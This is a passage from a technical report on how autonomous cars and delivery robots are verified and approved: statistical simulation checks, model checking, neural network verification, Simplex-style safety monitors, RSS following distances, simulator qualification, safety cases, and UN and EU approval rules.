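An error in the simulated behaviour of other drivers is harder to find. In Part I of the 2026 study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, each simulated driver sometimes overlooked a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the simulated crashes matched police statistics. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because the researchers had tuned the model to crash data, the match is weak evidence that the model would predict crashes in another city, or around a car that drives unlike a person.

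Other assumptions limit what these estimates cover. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles, so their crash rate applies to a car with perfect perception. Feng and colleagues left weather out of their traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probabilities mean little unless the traffic model is accurate, but argue that the method can still find dangerous situations when it isn't.

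### Checking the estimate

Li and colleagues criticise studies of driving systems for publishing failure rates without evidence that they are statistically valid. A basic check for importance sampling is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of all runs, including those that passed:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. For the robot's 700 runs it is about 93, so the campaign gives about as much information about ordinary crossings as 93 plain runs would. That is far too few to rule out a failure rate of five in a million, and the team could have known this without discovering the second weakness.

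Another useful check is to repeat the whole procedure from different starting distributions. If the estimates disagree by more than their stated errors, the procedure has probably missed something. Teams can also compare the method with plain sampling on milder events, such as near misses, that are common enough for both methods to estimate. Agreement on these events is encouraging, but the worst failures may have different causes.

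To limit extreme weights, a team can draw half of its runs from natural conditions. No weight can then exceed 2, so one surprising failure no longer ruins the estimate. The team still needs enough natural runs to find failures that the other half misses. About 600,000 natural runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the robot's second weakness at least once, and would take the 10,000 simulators ten minutes.

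*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a formal guarantee for a limited number of runs. DNV, the Norwegian certification company behind that work, describes the procedure's three stages in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*: finding the region where failures are likely, concentrating the tests there, and certifying the resulting probability. The certificate gives a margin of error and the confidence that the estimate falls within it. It can't correct errors in the assumed probabilities.

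Importance sampling does not reduce the number of natural runs needed to rule out failures that nobody has targeted. Even if it puts the probability of failure from each of the robot's known weaknesses at one in a billion, the bound from the failure-free natural runs still limits what the team can claim overall. To make a stronger claim, the team needs more natural runs or an argument from the robot's design that no other kind of failure can occur.

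## Proving parts of the system and monitoring the rest in operation

Engineers can avoid some of the runs that a purely statistical claim would need by arguing from the robot's design. They can prove that one part of the software always behaves correctly, or add a simple monitor that intervenes when a complicated part fails. They can also restrict where the robot works, so that there is less to test.

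### How a model checker explores every state

A model checker works on an abstract model of a program, which consists of the states the program can be in and the moves it can make from each. Suppose the delivery robot must never drive with its parcel hatch unlocked. The hatch program checks that the wheels have stopped, then unlocks the hatch. The drive program checks that the hatch is locked, then starts the wheels. Each program can be idle, have just checked, or have acted, so the two together have 3 × 3 = 9 states.

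1. The model checker starts with both programs idle.
2. After one move, either the hatch program or the drive program has made its check. That adds two states.
3. Two moves lead to three new states. In one of them, both programs have checked and both found that it was safe to go ahead.
4. From there, one program acts while the other still relies on its earlier check.
5. On the fourth move the other program acts too, and the robot drives off with its hatch unlocked. The model checker reports the sequence of moves that led there.

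The model checker records the states it has visited, so it never explores one twice. If the engineers make each check and the action after it a single uninterruptible step, the robot can reach only three states, and all three satisfy the rule.

Because a model checker controls the order in which programs take turns, it can find timing faults like the one that stopped Remote Agent. Pecheur writes that a model checker can explore millions of states in a few hours. But the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, just as the number of test cases does. For example, twenty programs with three states each have 3^20 combined states, or about 3.5 billion.

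Symbolic model checking represents sets of states by the conditions they satisfy, such as "hatch locked and battery above 20 per cent", instead of handling each state separately. This often makes it possible to check much larger systems, but in the worst case the conditions themselves grow exponentially.

In Pecheur's experience, building the model took more effort than running the model checker. Someone has to translate the program into the checker's language and leave out enough detail to make the search feasible, and the resulting proof does not cover the omitted details.

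### Proving two parts separately

Two components with 10,000 states each can have 100 million states in combination. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids searching them all by checking each component against a short description of what the other one promises. For the delivery robot, the two components could be the planner and the brake controller:

- The planner never exceeds 3 metres per second and always leaves enough room to stop, assuming that the brakes take effect within 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
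- The brake controller delivers that braking, assuming that the robot never exceeds 3 metres per second.

At top speed the robot travels 0.6 metres during the delay and another 2.25 metres while braking, so the planner has to keep 2.85 metres clear. If each guarantee takes five states to describe, each check covers at most 50,000 states. Together they cover at most 100,000 states instead of 100 million.

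The argument is valid rather than circular if each proof relies only on what the other component did earlier. The robot starts at rest with working brakes, so both guarantees hold at the beginning. If they have held up to some moment, the two proofs show that they hold for one more step, and so on. Without this order in time, both components could violate their guarantees at once without contradicting either proof, because each proof assumes that the other component's guarantee holds.

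Choosing the assumptions takes skill, because each must demand enough for the first proof to succeed but no more than the other component can meet. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* describes software that finds suitable assumptions automatically, and its trial on the program that executes plans on NASA's experimental K9 rover. Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) report case studies in which this approach scaled significantly better than checking the whole system at once.

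Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, propose something similar for systems that contain AI. Engineers would verify the conventional components while assuming that the AI components are correct, which the paper calls relative verification. It is difficult to define "correct" for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Sifakis and Harel expect the definition to involve a probability, in which case the proof has to rest on a statistical test.

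### NASA's planners and Livingstone PathFinder

Brat and Jonsson set out a plan for combining several kinds of proof in the software of a Mars rover:

| Part of the software | Method | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Device controllers | Static analysis, which examines the code without running it | No errors such as reading past the end of an array |
| Device controllers | Model checking | The right response to each event |
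| The planner's model of the rover | Model checking | No contradictions or ambiguities |
| The planner's own code | Static analysis and automatically generated tests | Correct handling of plans, such as the order of tasks |
| Connections between parts | Assume-guarantee reasoning | Parts that work separately also work together |

Brat and Jonsson also wanted software to write some of the code from specifications, in a form that is easy to check. None of this proves that the planner always finds a good plan, and they called it "somewhat futile" to search the same enormous set of states that the planner searches. They estimated that model checking could handle a few thousand lines of code, enough for a wheel controller. They acknowledged that research in this area had produced few practical results, and that only field tests can show whether a wheel behaves as its controller assumes.

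Livingstone PathFinder is a NASA tool that did produce results. It tests Livingstone, the program that diagnosed faults for Remote Agent. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, describe it as a cross between testing and model checking. The tool runs the real diagnosis program inside a simulator, but explores a whole tree of possible events:

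1. An engineer writes a script of commands and faults, for example "open the valve, close it, and let any one of these sensors fail at any point".
2. The tool applies the next command or fault to the simulated spacecraft. Livingstone learns about commands but not about faults.
3. Livingstone receives the simulated sensor readings and lists possible diagnoses.
4. The tool compares these with the fault it actually injected.
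5. It then returns to a saved state and tries a different event.

Lindsey and Pecheur applied the tool to a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model has 535 components and about 10^55 possible states. With their larger script, the tool searched 10,216 states at 51 a minute, or a little over three hours in total. This covered every state the script allowed but almost none of the model's possible states.

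The number of errors depended heavily on the oracle. When the tool required at least one diagnosis to match the true state exactly, it reported 9,621 errors, of which all but 137 were trivial. A stuck valve, for example, has no symptoms until somebody tries to move it. A looser rule, which counted an error only if every diagnosis named something that hadn't failed, left five errors, all worth investigating. In one, a helium valve had stuck open, and Livingstone mostly attributed the problem to the switch that reports the valve's position. Specialists fixed this by adjusting the fault probabilities in the model. Another test exposed a bug in how Livingstone restored its saved states.

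The order of the search also affected how quickly the tool found its first error under the looser rule. It took almost three hours and 8,648 states when it followed each sequence to its end before trying another, but less than four minutes and 154 states when it tried all short sequences first.

The simulator and Livingstone used the same model of the propulsion system. This isolates mistakes in the diagnosis program, but if the model described a valve incorrectly, the simulator and Livingstone would share the mistake and the tool would report no error.

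### Neural networks

Tools for verifying neural networks compute with whole ranges of inputs instead of individual test points. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 2y), where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every layer gives bounds on the network's output for every input in the range. If the bounds are too wide to prove the requirement, the tool splits the range and checks each piece separately. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does in exhaustive simulation.

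Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. A typical question was whether small changes to an image could alter a network's classification of it. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than no proof. The tool α,β-CROWN won. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

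These questions concern a single pass through a network, but for a controller, engineers need to know what happens when each output changes the next input. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their tool CLIPPER with five others on 12 such problems. Eight of the systems met their requirements, and CLIPPER proved this for six. The table shows some of the results.

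| System | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation task | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

The drone may be safe even if CLIPPER can't prove it, because the box CLIPPER uses to enclose all the states the system could be in at each step is always somewhat too large. If the box grew by an unnecessary 10 per cent at every step, it would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps and would almost certainly overlap with an unsafe state. *Vancomycert* (2026) gives this build-up of errors as the reason such tools can only look a limited time ahead. Fifty steps also cover only a very small part of a robot's eight-hour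 shift.

Engineers can avoid the time limit by finding a region of safe states that the system never leaves. They only have to prove that one step from anywhere in the region ends inside it, but finding a suitable region is the hard part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to formulate such problems for α,β-CROWN and how to train a controller together with its proof.

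Cameras remain a weak point because nobody can write down the set of all images of a pedestrian. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's state and two for other variation in the picture. That makes the problem small enough to check, but a proof would cover only images the second network can produce, and a real camera with a wet lens may produce others.

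### A simple controller behind a complex one

If engineers can't prove that a complex controller is safe, they can limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a checker watches the complex controller and a simple fallback can replace it:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The checker calculates whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more cycle of that command.
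3. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes control.
4. Once the system is well away from danger, the complex controller may take over again.

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex more narrowly, as a design that shuts the system down when it detects a hazard. They present their own version, in which a trusted system keeps providing a minimal service, as an extension of Simplex.

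For the car on the wet road, the fallback could simply be full braking. The checker looks at the distance to the pedestrian every 0.1 seconds, switching takes another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. The car brakes at 4 metres per second every second and has to stop 3 metres away, so with v in metres per second the fallback must take over when the distance falls to

0.4 × v + v²/8 + 3

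At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this is 5.6 + 24.1 + 3 = 32.7 metres. The rule doesn't restrict the complex controller before that point, and it doesn't depend on why the controller failed to brake.

A rule this short is a good candidate for proof. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) uses a similar one in a controller for a driverless freight train. The train's position can take infinitely many values, but the controller can only accelerate, coast or brake. Engineers can therefore group the inputs into a finite number of classes that the controller should treat alike, and test representatives of each class in the right sequences. Passing all the tests proves that the controller follows its model, provided the program has no more states or branches than the engineers assumed. They can check that assumption by analysing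 the code, which should also reveal a gap like the one between 53 and 54 km/h in the braking software's table.

### What the monitor leaves to validate

Even a proven rule fails if its inputs or assumptions are wrong. Suppose the complex controller never brakes and the fallback takes over when the checker measures 32.7 metres:

| What differs from the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The car stops 3 metres from the pedestrian |
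| The sensor reads 10 per cent too far | The car stops about 3 centimetres away |
| Switching takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | The car hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h |
| The brakes achieve 3 metres per second every second instead of 4 | The car hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h |

Sensing is usually the hardest of these to validate. The freight train combines three position sensors with its own calculation. If their average confidence drops below 0.9, it slows to 8 metres per second, which cuts its stopping distance to about 33 metres. But a sensor can report high confidence when its reading is wrong. If all four estimates have equal weight and one sensor slowly drifts until it is off by 100 metres, the combined position is off by about 33 metres and the confidence doesn't change. The train could overshoot its stopping point by that much even though its software is correct.

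A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of statistical testing a system needs. Suppose the complex controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 crossings, and the monitor misses one such situation in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the robot has an accident once in 10 million crossings. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 30 million runs without a failure. Testing the two parts separately takes about 30,000 ordinary crossings and 3,000 dangerous situations.

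Independence is a strong assumption, though. If low sun causes 1 per cent of the controller's mistakes and also blinds the monitor, accidents become about 11 times as frequent. Using a different kind of sensor for the monitor helps, but fog or heavy spray can affect several kinds at once.

Tests of the fallback need to start at the moments when it would have to take over, such as halfway round a bend. The fallback also has to be safe for everyone nearby. Full braking may save a pedestrian but cause a collision with the lorry behind, and a drone can't stop its motors in flight. Sifakis and Harel stress that the monitor must detect a problem early enough for the trusted system to prevent harm, which requires a detailed understanding of how the machine moves.

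Some monitors learn what normal operation looks like instead of applying a fixed rule. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) trained a neural network on the control signals of normal drone flights to flag unusual patterns. It detected signs of indecision with a precision of up to 96 per cent and warned of unsafe states up to 50 seconds ahead. Up to 89 per cent of unsafe states followed unusual patterns, so at least 11 per cent occurred without them.

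Precision also depends on how often danger occurs. If one flight in 10,000 is dangerous and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for every dangerous flight. A learned monitor is a useful early warning, but it lacks the main advantage of Simplex, a checker simple enough to prove correct.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such rules for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns principles such as "don't hit the car in front" and "right of way is given, not taken" into formulas. If a car gets closer to another than the formulas allow, it must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking.

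For a car following another, the minimum gap is

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)²/(2 × b) − u²/(2 × B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and ρ the response time. The formula assumes the worst within stated limits. The rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at up to B.

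Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s. The rear car takes ρ = 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at b = 4 m/s² or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, about 30 metres is enough.

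Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids having to check every possible sequence of events because its proof only needs to show that safety is preserved from one moment to the next. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly stays safe, however long the journey. If every driver obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions of the kinds the rules cover.

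Critics point out that the guarantee depends on numbers somebody has to choose. A high value for B leaves gaps that other drivers will fill, but if B is too low, the gap is too short when the car in front brakes harder than expected. If that car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car in the example needs 97 metres, not 58. Mobileye replies that human drivers make the same trade-off without stating it, and that regulators should set the numbers openly. This is a fair reply about who should choose, but it doesn't make any particular choice safe. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption such a model has to make but doesn't set their values.

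In a 2019 paper, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out that slopes, bends and slippery patches change how well a car can brake, sometimes halfway through a stop. The original formula also compares only where the cars come to rest. Suppose the front car is on ice, travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, while the rear car is on dry road, travelling at 20 and braking at 8. Both need 25 metres to stop, so with no response delay the formula requires no gap. But the rear car gains more than 8 metres on the front car before their speeds match. The researchers extended the formula to cover this case, but the car then needs information about the ice ahead.

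Another objection is that RSS defines when a car is to blame, which is different from preventing injuries. The rules partly address this by requiring a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. They can't help if the car fails to see a pedestrian. Mobileye treats sensing as a separate problem and proposes building two independent systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, and validating each on much less data than a single system would need. As with the robot's monitor, this saving depends on the systems not failing together.

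### Working in fewer conditions

Narrowing the operational design domain reduces the number of cases directly. The street crossing had 20 parameters with five values each, or 95 trillion combinations. Suppose the robot's operator allows it to work only in dry weather, by day and on a few mapped streets, which fixes six of the parameters. The remaining 14 have

5^14 = 6,103,515,625

combinations, and the 10,000 simulators need 71 days instead of 3,000 years. If the operator also halves the range of each remaining parameter, for example by choosing streets with slower traffic, three values cover it at the same spacing. That leaves 3^14, or about 4.8 million combinations, which take 80 minutes.

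Real-world restrictions have a similar effect, though its size is harder to calculate. Sifakis and Harel write that driving within a fixed area leaves "vastly fewer possible interactions and configurations", and that operators can install extra sensors along the route. They see a large gap between such a service and a car that can drive anywhere.

The restriction helps only if the robot stays within it. Rain can start while the robot is in the middle of the road, so the robot has to notice the rain and still be able to reach the pavement. The engineers must therefore test some wet crossings. If rain can start in any of the ten seconds of a crossing, or not at all, the 4.8 million cases become 53 million and take about 15 hours to run. This is still manageable because the robot only has to reach safety in the rain, not complete a whole shift in it.

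Some limits are much easier to monitor than others. A robot can compare its position with a map, but its sensors may not detect black ice, and a rule such as "no roadworks" requires it to recognise roadworks of every kind. A robot that doesn't detect that it has left its domain keeps operating in untested conditions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast suggest dividing the domain into many small ones, such as "dry and flat" and "wet and downhill", each with its own safe distances. This makes the proofs simpler but shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has correctly identified which small domain it is in.

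### From design time to run time

Sifakis and Harel see these methods as part of a shift in engineering. Engineers traditionally list hazards during design and build in a way to detect, contain and recover from each one. Sifakis and Harel cite a list of 37 types of failure for light vehicles, many of them hard to analyse because they result from chance or from what people and animals do. A separate classification for autonomous vehicles has 176 types of hazard. They argue that treating each hazard separately is practical for failures of electromechanical parts, but that these are only a small share of the risks. For the rest, they observe a trend towards assurance while the system is running, with a trusted monitor that reacts to a violated requirement whatever caused it.

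The argument is persuasive for hazards that lead to the same measurable danger. The stopping rule works whether the car failed to brake because of a software bug, a strange shadow or a faulty map. But somebody still has to list the requirements, and a monitor for collisions won't detect a robot that splashes people. Sifakis and Harel also give the example of four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop and wait for one another forever. Each car obeys the right-of-way rule, so a monitor that checks only that rule would not detect the deadlock.

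When systems change themselves in operation, even more of the verification moves from before deployment into operation. Pecheur suggests that such a system could verify the affected parts on board before adopting a change, although a spacecraft's computer would have little time and memory for this.

Sifakis and Harel consider formal proof infeasible for a whole autonomous system, and simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate it. They don't claim that monitors can replace simulation. They say run-time assurance needs considerable further research, and their paper reports no measurements of how many accidents such assurance would prevent.

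## Whether simulated results hold in the world, and how approval decisions use them

A system can pass every simulated test and still fail on a real street, because every simulator leaves something out. David Alderson and the control engineer John Doyle described the background to this problem in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications for Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), and the safety researcher David Woods later named the problem Doyle's catch. Woods writes that simulation tools are now so powerful that it is "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if conditions are idealised enough. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration may need to be much more robust before anyone can rely on it.

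A simulator can be credible for one use but not for another. Liu and colleagues assumed perfect perception, which is reasonable for studying how Autoware plans but not for deciding whether to approve a car.

### Comparing simulated runs with real ones

Engineers check a simulator by carrying out the same tests in it and on a track:

1. They state the use, for example "predicting where this car stops on a wet road from 30 to 60 km/h".
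2. They run the tests on a track and record everything that could affect the result, such as the exact speed and the road's grip.
3. They repeat each test in the simulator with the recorded values.
4. They measure the difference.
5. They limit their claims to the range of conditions they compared.

The table applies this to the car from the earlier examples, which reacts in half a second and slows by 4 metres per second every second. The track figures are invented for illustration.

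| Speed | Stopping distance in the simulator | Stopping distance on the track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.8 m | 13.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 21.0 m | 21.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 31.1 m | 32.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 60 km/h | 43.1 m | 44.9 m | 1.8 m |

The simulated car always stops too soon, and the error grows with speed. This matters most when the car passes a test narrowly. Braking from 55 km/h with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the simulated car stops 3.2 metres from the pedestrian and just satisfies the ten-foot rule. The error at that speed is about 1.5 metres, so the real car would stop about 1.7 metres away and break the rule. The engineers can correct the braking model, or they can accept a simulated pass only if the car stops at least 2 metres farther away than the rule requires. With either remedy, they still wouldn't know how large the error is at 90 km/h or on an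 icy road.

Real runs also differ from one another. If stopping distances from 50 km/h vary by half a metre across ten track runs, engineers can't expect the simulator to match each run more closely than that, so they have to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

Accuracy is only one of five properties that officials look at under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the European rules for driverless vehicles. They also consider what the simulator is capable of, whether its data and algorithms are correct, whether the people using it have the right training, and whether it suits the operational design domain. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a similar annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. (A toolchain is the set of programs that together make up the simulation.)

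### How far the comparison can carry a claim

Comparing passes and failures, without measuring distances, gives surprisingly weak support for claims about rare events. A real failure occurs either in a case that the simulator also fails or in one that it wrongly passes, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of wrong passes

Suppose the delivery robot passes 3 million random crossings in the simulator. With 95 per cent confidence, its simulated failure rate is then below 3 in 3 million, or one in a million. The team also repeats 60 randomly chosen crossings on real streets, and the results agree every time. By the same formula, the rate of wrong passes, where the robot passes in the simulator but fails on the street, is below 3/60, or 5 per cent. The team can therefore claim only that the robot fails in no more than about 5 per cent of real crossings. Lowering the limit on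 wrong passes to one in a million would take 3 million real crossings that all agreed with the simulator, and that many real crossings would be enough to measure the failure rate without it.

Engineers can trust a simulation in cases they haven't physically tested if they understand where its errors come from. In the braking example, they know the physics and have measured an error of at most 1.8 metres, so a simulated stop 9 metres from the pedestrian is convincing even though nobody repeated that exact stop with a real car. Simulated camera images are much harder to trust because a small difference from a real image may have no effect on a neural network or may make it miss a pedestrian, and engineers have no comparable formula for predicting which.

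### Gaps that researchers have measured

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between simulation and reality for a whole driving system in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car controlled by Baidu's Apollo. They picked some cases that were safe in the simulator and some that weren't, and repeated them with a real car on a track. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the runs based on unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of those based on safe cases were safe.

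These results support using simulation to choose track tests, because more than half of the suspicious cases were real problems and a false alarm takes up only some track time. They give little support for relying on a simulated pass alone, since about one in 15 was wrong. The samples were small, though, and the figures apply to one car, one simulator and one kind of encounter.

Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) provide indirect evidence for cameras in *CyCADA*. They trained two versions of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, one on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and the other on photographs of European streets. On real photographs, the version trained on the game scored 21.7 out of 100 for how well its labels overlapped with the correct ones, while the other scored 67.4. The study concerns training in simulation rather than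 testing in it, and simulated images have improved since. But it shows that images that look realistic to people can be very different for a network.

Simulated traffic can look more accurate than it is if researchers have tuned it to crash records, as Liu and colleagues did. A fairer test would compare it with records from a city whose data were not used in the tuning.

*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes a more general procedure. The researchers chose the safety measures that matter most for a given test and operational design domain, then developed a method for comparing virtual and real results on those measures. They checked the method against track tests at Transport Canada's Motor Vehicle Test Centre.

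### The 2026 standard for simulators

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a common method for qualifying virtual test environments of this kind. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported its release on 5 November 2026. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

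PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard because fewer people have to agree on it.

The method qualifies a simulator at three levels: performance, development process, and usage. For the braking simulator, performance would presumably include the errors in the table above. Process might cover how the developers checked the program and recorded changes to it, and usage might cover whether engineers kept to speeds between 30 and 60 km/h. Separating usage from performance makes sense because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results when used for the wrong conditions.

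Using a qualified simulator does not guarantee that a car is safe or that it will be approved. According to Highways News, the standard can support the evidence a manufacturer submits under the new UN rules but does not replace those rules. Daniel Quirke of the driving-software company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it but hoped it would develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". His comment suggests that simulators built from neural networks, which learn to generate camera images or traffic from recordings, may still need a separate qualification method.

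### Safety cases

Approval rules increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The delivery robot's team might claim that the robot is acceptably safe on certain mapped streets in dry weather and daylight. It would then divide this into smaller claims:

- The robot stops in time for every pedestrian it detects. The evidence is 3 million simulated crossings, plus track tests of its brakes.
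- It detects pedestrians reliably. The evidence is recordings from those streets and track tests with dummies, including some with a dirty lens.
- It notices when rain starts and gets off the road. The evidence is simulated crossings with rain starting at different moments, plus tests of the rain sensor.
- The operator finds and corrects problems. The evidence is an outside audit and reports from the robots in service.

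A reviewer can now challenge each claim separately. If the simulator gives the robot every pedestrian's exact position, 3 million simulated crossings support the claim about stopping but not the one about detection. Running more of them won't help with the detection claim, though a few hundred hours of street recordings might.

Safety cases have a weakness, because the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who compiled the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer with the knowledge and authority to reject it.

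### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 had not yet been adopted when UN News (2026) reported the vote as the adoption of the rules. The United Nations (2026) called it a draft in a notice dated 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The global regulation does not by itself bind American manufacturers. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules.

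Neither set of rules demands exhaustive testing. When a co-chair of the drafting group presented them in March 2026, he explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN calls its approach multi-pillar, because it combines several sources of evidence that have different gaps:

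| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in many situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything outside the conditions in which engineers have checked the simulator |
| Track tests | Real sensing and braking in selected situations; the simulator's accuracy | Behaviour in the many situations nobody staged |
| Road tests | Behaviour among real people, including situations nobody listed | The rate of rare, severe crashes |
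| Audits | Whether the company manages hazards, suppliers and updates properly | How the vehicle behaves in a given situation |
| Monitoring in service | Rare failures and changes in traffic or streets | Safety before the first vehicles go into service |

The audits also cover how manufacturers manage safety. The draft global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system from development until after deployment, with regular independent internal and external audits, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

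Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires assessors to check that the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world results is enough to support the claims in the safety case. The tests must include conditions at the edges of the operational design domain, and some that require the vehicle to fall back to a safe state. Manufacturers must explain how they chose their scenarios and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which they judged coverage reasonable.

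None of the quoted paragraphs gives a minimum percentage. That is understandable, because 100 per cent of a list of sixty scenarios may cover less of a city than 40 per cent of a better list. But the manufacturer then has to propose both the list and the target, so the result depends heavily on how well the assessor can judge them.

Foretellix also writes that, under the regulation, miles driven are not evidence. This claim goes further than the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, which allow real-world results to count towards the combined coverage. The company sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in the stronger reading.

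Officials can run their own confirmatory tests, and may run some of them in a simulator. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these virtual tests would be expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists an amendment, proposed in June, that would make manufacturers document every toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. Track tests are a more independent check than tests in the manufacturer's simulator, which may repeat the manufacturer's mistakes, just as Livingstone and its simulator would have shared any error in their common model.

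### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. According to one of the regulation's recitals, on EUR-Lex, automated driving is too complex to judge by performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also document that their system is free of "unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The regulation includes criteria for assessing manufacturers' results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains".

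The regulation's indicative target is 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. Showing statistically that a system meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, by the failure-free bound. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years.

Manufacturers may register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. In 2026, the EU began to lift this limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for these systems in March. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*, published in June, covers valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

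Parking is a sensible place to start because its operational design domain is narrow. The car may drive only in suitable parking areas and at no more than 30 km/h. It must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. From 30 km/h, even the car on the wet road needs only about 9 metres to stop once its brakes engage.

The manufacturer adapts a short list of required test scenarios to the parking area. In one, testers put a small object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a bend, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop each time and continue once the way is clear. In others, someone crosses in front of the car, or another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the car. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for more scenarios.

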